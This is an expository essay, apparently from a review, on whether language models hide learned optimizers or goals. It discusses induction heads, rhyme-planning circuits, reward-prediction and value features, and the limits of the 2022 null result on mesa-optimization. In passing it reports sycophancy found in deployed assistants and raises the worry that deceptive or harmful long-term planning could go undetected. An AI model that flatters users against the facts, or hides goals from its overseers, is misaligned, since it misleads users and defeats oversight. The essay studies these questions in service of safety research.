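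Another transplant separated a word's meaning from the task. The researchers recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while the model translated the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Transplanting the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one instead changed the output language to English and kept the meaning the same.

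A model can complete a pattern with a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, using one group of heads for the content and another for the task. In at least one of the four models, some concept heads began as token-copying heads early in training. This is some evidence that abstract matching develops from literal copying.

### Induction over roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which even the meanings of the words don't matter. A prompt might contain "cup tree cup" and "lamp fox lamp", followed by "road pen". The examples follow the rule ABA, so the answer is "road". If they had followed ABB, the answer would be "pen". The researchers chose the tokens at random, so word associations learned in training didn't help. With two examples in the prompt, Llama3-70B was right 95% of the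 time.

They found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example and record which role each one plays. In "cup tree cup", the third token has the same role as the first.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the last item of each example and predict that the missing item has the same role.
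- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

The researchers reversed the first two items of every example to check that the first two groups of heads handle roles instead of words. The prompt became "tree cup cup", "fox lamp lamp" and "pen road". The correct answer was still "road", but now under the rule ABB. When they transplanted the heads' outputs from this prompt into the original one, the model's preference moved toward "pen". Since both prompts had the same correct answer, the transplanted outputs must have carried the role and not the answer.

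The heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular tokens, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that three heads in the first layer of a separate model have the main signatures of symbol abstraction heads.

Symbolic induction heads are mostly not induction heads in the 2022 sense. Across the heads of Llama3-70B, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, but 0.82 with function-vector scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads. This partly explains how a model gets from worked examples to a representation of the task, which ablations leave open. For this task, the model finds the role that came last in each example. The mechanism adapts to context, but there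 is no sign that it searches by generating several rules and comparing them.

### When "copy and complete" stops being a limit

The literal rule can only output a token that has already followed the current one, while concept heads can output a new word. Symbolic induction can match items that share only their place in a pattern.

If two items can count as similar because of any property that earlier layers compute, the match-and-copy rule hardly limits the whole computation. If a head matched a chess position to a strategically similar one earlier in the prompt, then copied forward a representation of the plan that worked there, the head itself would only be doing a lookup. Most of the computation would happen in the layers that recognize strategic similarity and those that turn the plan into a move, and either could involve search. The case against search and objectives in the copying circuit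 therefore applies only to the head.

Transformers can also chain lookups. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through trees. It contained "deduction heads", a variant of induction heads. Suppose the prompt lists the connections 1→2, 1→3 and 3→5 and gives 5 as the goal. One layer looks up what leads to 5 and retrieves 3, and the next looks up what leads to 3 and retrieves 1. The network can therefore compute several steps of the path before it produces any output.

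This is the clearest case of induction-like heads in a computation directed at a goal. It is only a weak case of search, because each node in a tree has only one parent, so working upward from the goal never involves a choice between routes.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) covers a harder version. It constructs a transformer that performs depth-first search, which follows one branch and backs up when that branch fails. With k layers, the transformer can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 3 steps for four layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. The paper also proves that training on suitably chosen examples, with the intermediate steps written out, can find this solution.

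Trying branches and abandoning the bad ones is search by the 2019 definition. But as with the gradient-descent constructions, the proof doesn't cover training on ordinary text.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported direct evidence that a deployed language model prepares for words it has not yet written. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" (described in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the plan?*, 2026).

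Before the model began the second line, its activations at the line break contained a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this component, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. When they inserted a component for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.

Suppressing the "rabbit" component changed how the model built the line as well as how it ended. One continuation was "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison that had led up to "rabbit".

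This settles part of the 2020 dispute over lookahead, because at least one model trained on text does choose some words to fit a word that comes later. The evidence comes from a small number of examples in one proprietary model, so outside researchers could not reproduce it directly.

### Planning in open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning inside a model. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write text that prepares for the word (backward planning).

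Being able to read a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model planned it. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would have no need to plan, yet a researcher could predict many of its future tokens from its activations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction for rhymes, counting a place where rhyme information is readable as a causally active planning site only if replacing the activation there redirects the rhyme.

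Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activations over lines ending in each sound and took the difference. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new sound about as often as it normally rhymed with the first line. In one example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

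They tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second line, then asking the model to supply a last word. Without the first line, the model had no direct evidence that it was completing a rhyme. All 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyming sound more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading toward that sound.

Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result from the Qwen-3 family. They steered the models toward a new rhyme by editing features, which are internal variables that each respond to one concept. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters often produced the new rhyme, so they planned forward. But the lines they wrote after the edit did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did.

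The two studies used different standards, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues tested only whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen compared two lines while still pushing the model toward the new rhyme, which may have hidden a small difference between the lines. Backward planning in couplets therefore seems to be real but weak in models of this size.

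Planning is clearer over a single word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model usually continued with "an" because a feature for "accountant" was active. Turning such features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made "an" much more likely in models that had wrongly produced "a". The two smallest models always continued with "a".

### How the plan reaches the second line

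Maar and colleagues traced much of the rhyme plan in Gemma2 9B, an open model, to two attention heads. When they steered one couplet toward a new rhyme, the new continuation's score minus the original's rose from −2.6 to 5.48. Giving only these two heads their outputs from the steered run raised the difference to 4.61, which is 89% of the effect. In three other couplets, the two heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect.

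The heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it, and MLP layers turn the information the heads bring forward into particular words. These heads retrieve information from earlier text, as induction heads do, but they attend to the same two positions throughout the second line, whatever the current token is, so they aren't matching it to an earlier occurrence. They contribute little when the model answers questions, a task for which it relies on other heads.

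Hanna and Ameisen found a similar route in Qwen-3 and partly explained where the heads attend. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for its rhyming sound are stored. Their main method takes attention patterns as given, so they had to establish this step with separate interventions.

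### Whether a rhyme plan is search or agency

Planning a rhyme meets more of the checklist's criteria than copying does. The plan adapts to context and includes a represented target, and editing that target changes the result.

It is less certain that the model searches. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" would fit a model that held several candidates and kept the strongest, but the model might have found "habit" only after "rabbit" was removed. The circuits in open models look more like steering toward a stored target than generating lines and comparing them, which in Demski's terms is control rather than selection. A rhyming sound is also a weak objective, since it marks some words as suitable but doesn't necessarily measure how good a whole line is.

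These results also don't show that the model has a goal about the world. A model that only predicted text accurately would behave the same way, because poets choose words with the rhyme in mind. For example, if the noun after "a" or "an" will be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with 0.2, the right probability for "an" is 0.8. A model has to anticipate the noun to calculate this, but it doesn't need to prefer one noun to another.

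Training may affect how well a model plans. When a model learns from existing text, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model's own choice would have led to a dead end. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may strengthen it because the model has to continue from its mistakes. In their experiments, larger models also planned better. The models in both studies are much less capable than the best models of 2026, so their weak planning is poor evidence of how well the best models plan.

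*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports a looser kind of search, in which a model moves through a store of concepts. When models look for concepts in an open-ended task, their activations differ between exploring new areas and exploiting one they have found, much as a foraging animal's behavior does. This doesn't show that a model scores candidates against an objective.

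### Reward-prediction errors in Llama

A system that learns from rewards needs to estimate how good its options are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for such estimates in Llama 3 70B while it learned a simple game from its prompt.

In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. After each action, the algorithm calculates how far the result differed from the estimate:

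δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over the actions available in the new state. δ is called the temporal difference error, and the algorithm adds a fraction of it to the old estimate. Suppose "left" has an estimated value of 2 and brings no immediate reward, but leads to a state where the best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If the fraction is one half, the new estimate is 3.25.

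In each round of the game, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then left or right again to receive a reward. Llama was prompted to maximize reward. It played 30 rounds, with random actions in the first seven, and did clearly better than chance. Q-learning described its choices better than a model that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeated whichever actions had been most common.

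Demircan and colleagues then broke Llama's activations into features. One feature in the 34th of its 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. Turning this feature off made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner, but turning off an unrelated feature in the same layer did not make it less like a Q-learner.

The intervention shows that the feature matters, but not that Llama runs Q-learning. A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature shares only about a third of its variance with the error. The game can also be solved more simply, because it has only four possible pairs of choices and each always gives the same reward. A player can therefore repeat the best pair found so far, and seven random rounds have an 87% chance, or 1 − (3/4)^7, of including the best of the four. An induction-like lookup could find and repeat that pair, though the model would first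 have to compare the rewards. Demircan and colleagues did not test whether induction heads were involved.

Either way, the model has to rank options by their rewards to play well, so this is better evidence for the second and third properties on the checklist than the rhymes are. A stronger test would raise the represented value of one action and check whether Llama then chose it more often.

Two further experiments make it harder to infer that the model has a goal of its own. In one, Llama predicted the moves of a separate Q-learning program in a 5 × 5 grid instead of playing itself. Features resembling temporal difference errors appeared there too, and turning off four of them made the predictions worse. Llama was presumably keeping track of what the program had learned. The other experiment used a sequence of linked items with no rewards, and similar signals tracked which items tended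 to follow which. A model can therefore use such signals to predict another agent, or to learn a pattern, without pursuing rewards itself.

### Estimates of a model's own success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a language model's estimates of its own performance. They trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether the model would answer a problem correctly. The network needed less than 1% of the numbers in the residual stream, and its predictions were moderately accurate before the model had written anything. They call these numbers value neurons. Other numbers, which they call dopamine neurons, tracked changes in the chance of success, rising when a solution made unexpected progress and falling when it went wrong.

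They then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when the same number of neurons were zeroed at random. In the second layer, the damage was largely confined to reasoning, since accuracy fell by 3 points on one test of factual recall and rose by 3.6 points on another.

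Xu and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence, partly because the value neurons overlap with parts of the residual stream that carry unusually large numbers. Removing these neurons could therefore disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to value. In the fifth layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%, which looks more like general damage than the loss of a value estimate.

If the finding holds up, these models represent how well they are doing at a task. Such a forecast of success could be part of an objective, but only if the model uses it to choose what to do. The researchers used the dopamine neurons to guide a search for better solutions, but the search was run by a procedure outside the model.

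## What could be inferred in 2022 from seeing no optimizer

Olsson and colleagues published their paper in March 2022, well before the findings on rhyme planning and reward signals. They mention the concern that a learned optimizer might be behind in-context learning in a short list of safety implications near the end. They answer it in two sentences, first repeating their main result, that induction heads seem to be the primary mechanism of in-context learning, "at least in small models", and then adding, "We did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers."

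Earlier in the paper, Olsson and colleagues are less reassuring. They write that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context, and call it "an obvious future mechanism for such hidden optimization to occur", whether or not any occurs today. They also describe a danger that does not depend on an optimizer. Developers might assume that a network's behavior is fixed once training ends, but a prompt can change what a model does. Even if the prompt only locates a behavior the model already has, it may be one that nobody wanted in that situation.

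The two remarks are compatible, since one is about the models in the study and the other is mostly about later ones.

### How others used the result

At least one summary written on the day of publication left out the qualifier about small models. Pope (2022), in *AI Alignment Reading Group*, invited a mailing list at Oregon State University to discuss the paper and described it as an attempt to understand how GPT transformers adapt to their context. According to the invitation, the researchers argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning and find no evidence that mesa-optimization contributes to it. A reader of the invitation would have taken the result to apply to GPT models in general.

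Şahin and colleagues note that the phase change is widely cited as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning more broadly. This is different from claiming that there is no optimizer, but it makes that claim easier to believe, because if copying already accounts for in-context learning, there seems to be nothing left for an optimizer to explain.

Von Oswald argued in the opposite direction in a December 2023 talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*. His group's hypothesis was that "next token prediction is actually a gradient-based mesa-optimizer", which a model can reuse for in-context learning and perhaps for step-by-step reasoning. The evidence came from small transformers trained on synthetic sequences. *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* explains that which learning algorithm a model uses matters for safety,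 because one that resembles mesa-optimization could be more alarming than others.

### A simpler explanation for the suspected ability

In 2020, the main reason to suspect an optimizer inside GPT-3 was that the model improved at tasks while its weights stayed fixed. If a copying circuit produces that improvement, the improvement is no longer a reason to suspect an optimizer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher gives a 10% chance that a model contains an optimizer, and thinks in-context learning is certain if it does and 26% likely if it doesn't. Seeing in-context learning raises the estimate to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.26), or 30%. The researcher then learns that training produces a copying circuit, which gives any such model the same ability with or without an optimizer. The 26% should have been 100%, so the estimate goes back to 10%. It doesn't fall further, because the circuit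 removes a reason to believe in an optimizer without providing evidence against one.

The estimate returns to its earlier level only if the circuit explains the ability that raised the suspicion. In 2020 that ability was few-shot learning in GPT-3, but the 2022 case for induction heads was strongest for loss falling over the context in small attention-only models. Minegishi and colleagues point out that the induction-head account covers only cases where the answer is already in the context.

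Within those cases, copying can explain behavior that looks much more sophisticated. Park and colleagues (2025) gave language models random walks on a graph, in which each token is a neighbor of the one before. The models learned to continue the walks, and their internal representations of the tokens came to reflect the structure of the graph. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers copying as an explanation of how they do it. Whatever followed a token earlier in the walk must be one of its neighbors, so a head that copies it will give a valid answer without any map of the graph. This is simpler than the explanation the results had seemed to support, that models flexibly reorganize their representations to do the task.

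The ablations support this explanation, though not completely. In the forum version of the study, removing the strongest induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B steadily reduced accuracy, but the model still improved with more context. Weaker induction heads may have taken over, or another mechanism may also have contributed. Removing the strongest previous-token heads made accuracy level off as context grew, as the two-step circuit predicts.

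Garg and colleagues (2022) trained 12-layer transformers to learn from examples generated by small neural networks. The transformers did about as well as a network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. A commenter on the forum post *clarifying mesa optimization* said that averaging the nearest examples, which is roughly what an induction head does, can't account for this. But these transformers were trained specifically for few-shot learning, so the result shows that the architecture can learn to do this, not that it does so when trained on text.

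### Whether it is only a longer text

Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from induction heads in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, which tries to explain why people feel that an AI companion, a chatbot designed for an ongoing relationship, adapts to them. One source of this feeling is that the chatbot continues patterns the user introduced earlier, and they cite the induction head as a mechanism that does this. Because the head's weights don't change during a conversation, and the next conversation starts with the same circuit in the same state, they describe in-context learning as "an increasingly precise dependence on a growing pile of text" rather than as learning.

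The mechanism supports part of this description. Reading a name does not change an induction head, so it can complete "Dursley" only while an earlier "Dursley" remains in its input. Fabes and colleagues are also right that software outside the model can store facts about a user and put them back into the text later.

They go too far in saying that the circuit confirms how limited the adaptation is. Fixed weights limit what a model can keep, but not what it can compute from its input. A chess program that receives the full position before every move can search millions of continuations even if it keeps nothing between moves. The toy transformers also had fixed weights and started again with each prompt, yet they fitted a linear model to number pairs. Copying a name, fitting a line and planning a rhyme all depend on text, so "dependence on text" can't rule out an optimizer. The ablations they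 cite also come from small models, as they mention, while modern companions run on much larger ones.

Fabes and colleagues add that a companion never starts a conversation. When it seems to, a separate scheduling program has sent the model a prompt. They conclude that the companion has no motivation of its own that lasts from one turn to the next. This may be true, but agency in the sense of choosing outputs for their expected effects doesn't require initiative, since the chess program chooses its moves that way even though it moves only on its turn.

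### What the study could have detected

Failing to find an optimizer is informative only if the search would probably have found one that was there. Let p be the probability of an optimizer before the search, and m the probability that the search would miss it. If the search never gives a false alarm, the probability afterwards is

p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

If the prior probability of an optimizer is 30%, finding none in a search that would miss an optimizer 95% of the time lowers the probability to 0.285 / 0.985, or about 29%. If the search would miss an optimizer half the time, the probability falls to 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. Lowering it from 30% to 15% would require a search with nearly a 60% chance of detecting an optimizer.

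These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured m for the 2022 study. The study's coverage gives a rough idea of it:

| Models | Induction circuits read from the weights | Heads removed | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, one to six layers | Yes, in two-layer models | Yes, one at a time | None |
| With MLPs, one to six layers | No | Yes, one at a time | Not understood |
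| 13 million to 13 billion parameters | No | No full set | Not understood |

In two-layer attention-only models, m is probably low, because the researchers could trace the circuit and saw no serious alternative to it. But an optimizer was never likely there, because two attention layers leave little room for generating and comparing candidates. If the prior was 1%, even a perfect search could lower it by only one percentage point. The suspicion was about large models. The largest one in the study had more than 8 billion parameters in its MLP layers alone, and the researchers had no good way to interpret those layers.

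The measurements on larger models were also not designed to detect an optimizer. The prefix-matching score picks out only heads that find repeated text, and the in-context learning score would be high whether the predictions improved through copying or through optimization. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its algorithm rather than by its behavior, so no loss curve could have shown whether the models contained one.

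Later research tested the question more directly. Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple models that predict a quantity from a network's activations, to recover the next item in a synthetic sequence. The probes were more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts. This would be expected if successive layers improved an internal model, but any network that approaches its answer gradually might show the same trend. None of the six lines of evidence in the 2022 paper includes such a test.

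Even a head whose function researchers have identified might also do other things, because a network can pack several functions into the same components (superposition). In a forum discussion, Olah granted that there may be some superposition in induction heads but thought that most are "at least primarily induction heads". If so, those heads probably do little else, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the MLP layers.

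*clarifying mesa optimization* questions whether researchers should expect to find a distinct optimizer. It compares a trained network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster relies on heuristics, often learned in earlier games with time to calculate, and probably doesn't search a tree of moves. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't apply the same layer repeatedly, so a clean search algorithm would need similar machinery in many layers. A mixture of heuristics that borrow from search would take less space. One commenter replied that a general search process might be worth the space if it reduced the loss on many different tasks.

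If the network is such a mixture, researchers will find no clear red flag. The post predicts, for example, that a model would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could play both. It also says toy models are unlikely to reveal much about planning in large ones, and compares using them for this purpose to studying how babies plan hand movements to understand how adults would plan to take over the world.

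On this view, m is close to 1 for almost any search, even one far more thorough than the 2022 study. Finding no optimizer therefore gives people little reason to change their earlier estimate, whether it was 30% or 3%.

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, said on the AXRP podcast in February 2023 that whether findings from small models generalize to larger ones was partly an empirical question, and that there was not yet much data. The main evidence was the 2022 paper itself, which found a circuit from two-layer models in every transformer the team examined, up to 13 billion parameters. This shows that a mechanism can persist as models grow, but the larger models could still contain other mechanisms.

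Nanda also described what success in interpretability might look like. In a modest version, a team could spend two years and a great deal of effort checking a single system for signs of misalignment. The 2022 study was nothing like such an audit. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still says that researchers do not fully understand how models do what they do, and warns that deceptive behavior may go undetected.

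### Goals outside in-context learning

The 2020 debate linked learned optimizers to in-context learning, but the 2019 definition does not. The maze agent that heads for red objects has its goal in its weights and uses its surroundings only to locate them. A language model with a goal would also need to retrieve names and facts from its context, and induction heads are good at this. Researchers should therefore expect to find induction heads whether or not a model has goals, so finding them is little evidence either way.

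*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a reason why training on next-word prediction might still produce an optimizer. A model that must give good outputs for a wide variety of inputs may do better by searching for an answer, for instance by planning, than by memorizing an output for each situation. This advantage comes from the variety of inputs, so it would exist even if the model learned nothing new from its context. Like the arguments of 2020, this one is about what training favors, so it can't show what a particular network contains.

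A model may also acquire goals after it has learned to predict text. The 2022 study followed models during that stage, but deployed assistants usually go through further training. Fabes and colleagues trace an assistant's tendencies to two stages of training, both complete before a conversation begins. Pretraining gives the model a broad range of plausible responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then shifts it toward responses that score well with a second model trained on human comparisons of responses.

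Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's apparent beliefs at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found it consistently in five widely used assistants. They traced it partly to the ratings used in training, in which human raters and the models that imitate them sometimes preferred a convincing answer that confirmed the user's beliefs over an accurate one.

Such a tendency is in the weights before the user types anything, so an account of how models copy from context wouldn't explain where it comes from. The tendency isn't necessarily a goal. An assistant might have learned a simple rule of agreeing with stated opinions, or it might represent the user's approval and choose words likely to win it. Only the second would involve agency, but both could produce the same answers in ordinary conversations.

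Search can also take place across several passes through the network. As *clarifying mesa optimization* points out, a model that thinks step by step can do fairly complicated reasoning. Each token it generates becomes part of its input, which gets around the limit on the number of layers. The 2022 measurements recorded how well models predicted existing text, so they could not have detected a search that a model carried out in text it generated.

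All this limits what the 2022 result can show about agency, but the result is still relevant to the narrower suspicion of 2020, which was about the mechanism of in-context learning. The researchers had found that mechanism in the smallest models.

### One circuit under several definitions

Olsson and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a situation in which models develop an internal optimization algorithm. They don't say how they would recognize such an algorithm. This matters because, when each token has its own separate direction, copying what followed an earlier match is the same arithmetic as one step of gradient descent. Whether their sentence is true therefore depends on what counts as an optimizer:

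| What counts as an optimizer | Does the copying circuit count? | Status of the 2022 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Any computation that matches a step of optimization | Yes, with separate directions for tokens | False, since the team had described such a circuit under another name |
| A search for options that score well on a represented objective | No | True of the circuit the team could read, but largely untested in larger models |
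| Long-term planning toward a harmful outcome | No | True of that circuit, but the study did not test for such planning |

The first definition makes optimizers too common to be worrying. *clarifying mesa optimization* notes that sparse linear regression, or an attention layer that scans and reweights its inputs, might technically count as search. It says that whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization is not a meaningful question, and asks instead whether they can form long-term plans with catastrophic results. One commenter cared less about how much mesa-optimization occurs than about what the computation is for and how well it serves the model's values.

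Blaine's post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* says that gradient descent inside GPT would be "a very clear example of a mesa-optimizer". That label has often caused more alarm than the computation warrants. As with the toy models, fitting a line to the examples in a prompt would not give GPT a goal about the world.

The apparent conflict between the 2022 sentence and von Oswald's talk is therefore only partly about words. In one account the layers refine an internal model, while in the other they look up a match. Researchers could test for this difference in a pretrained model without first agreeing on what to call an optimizer.
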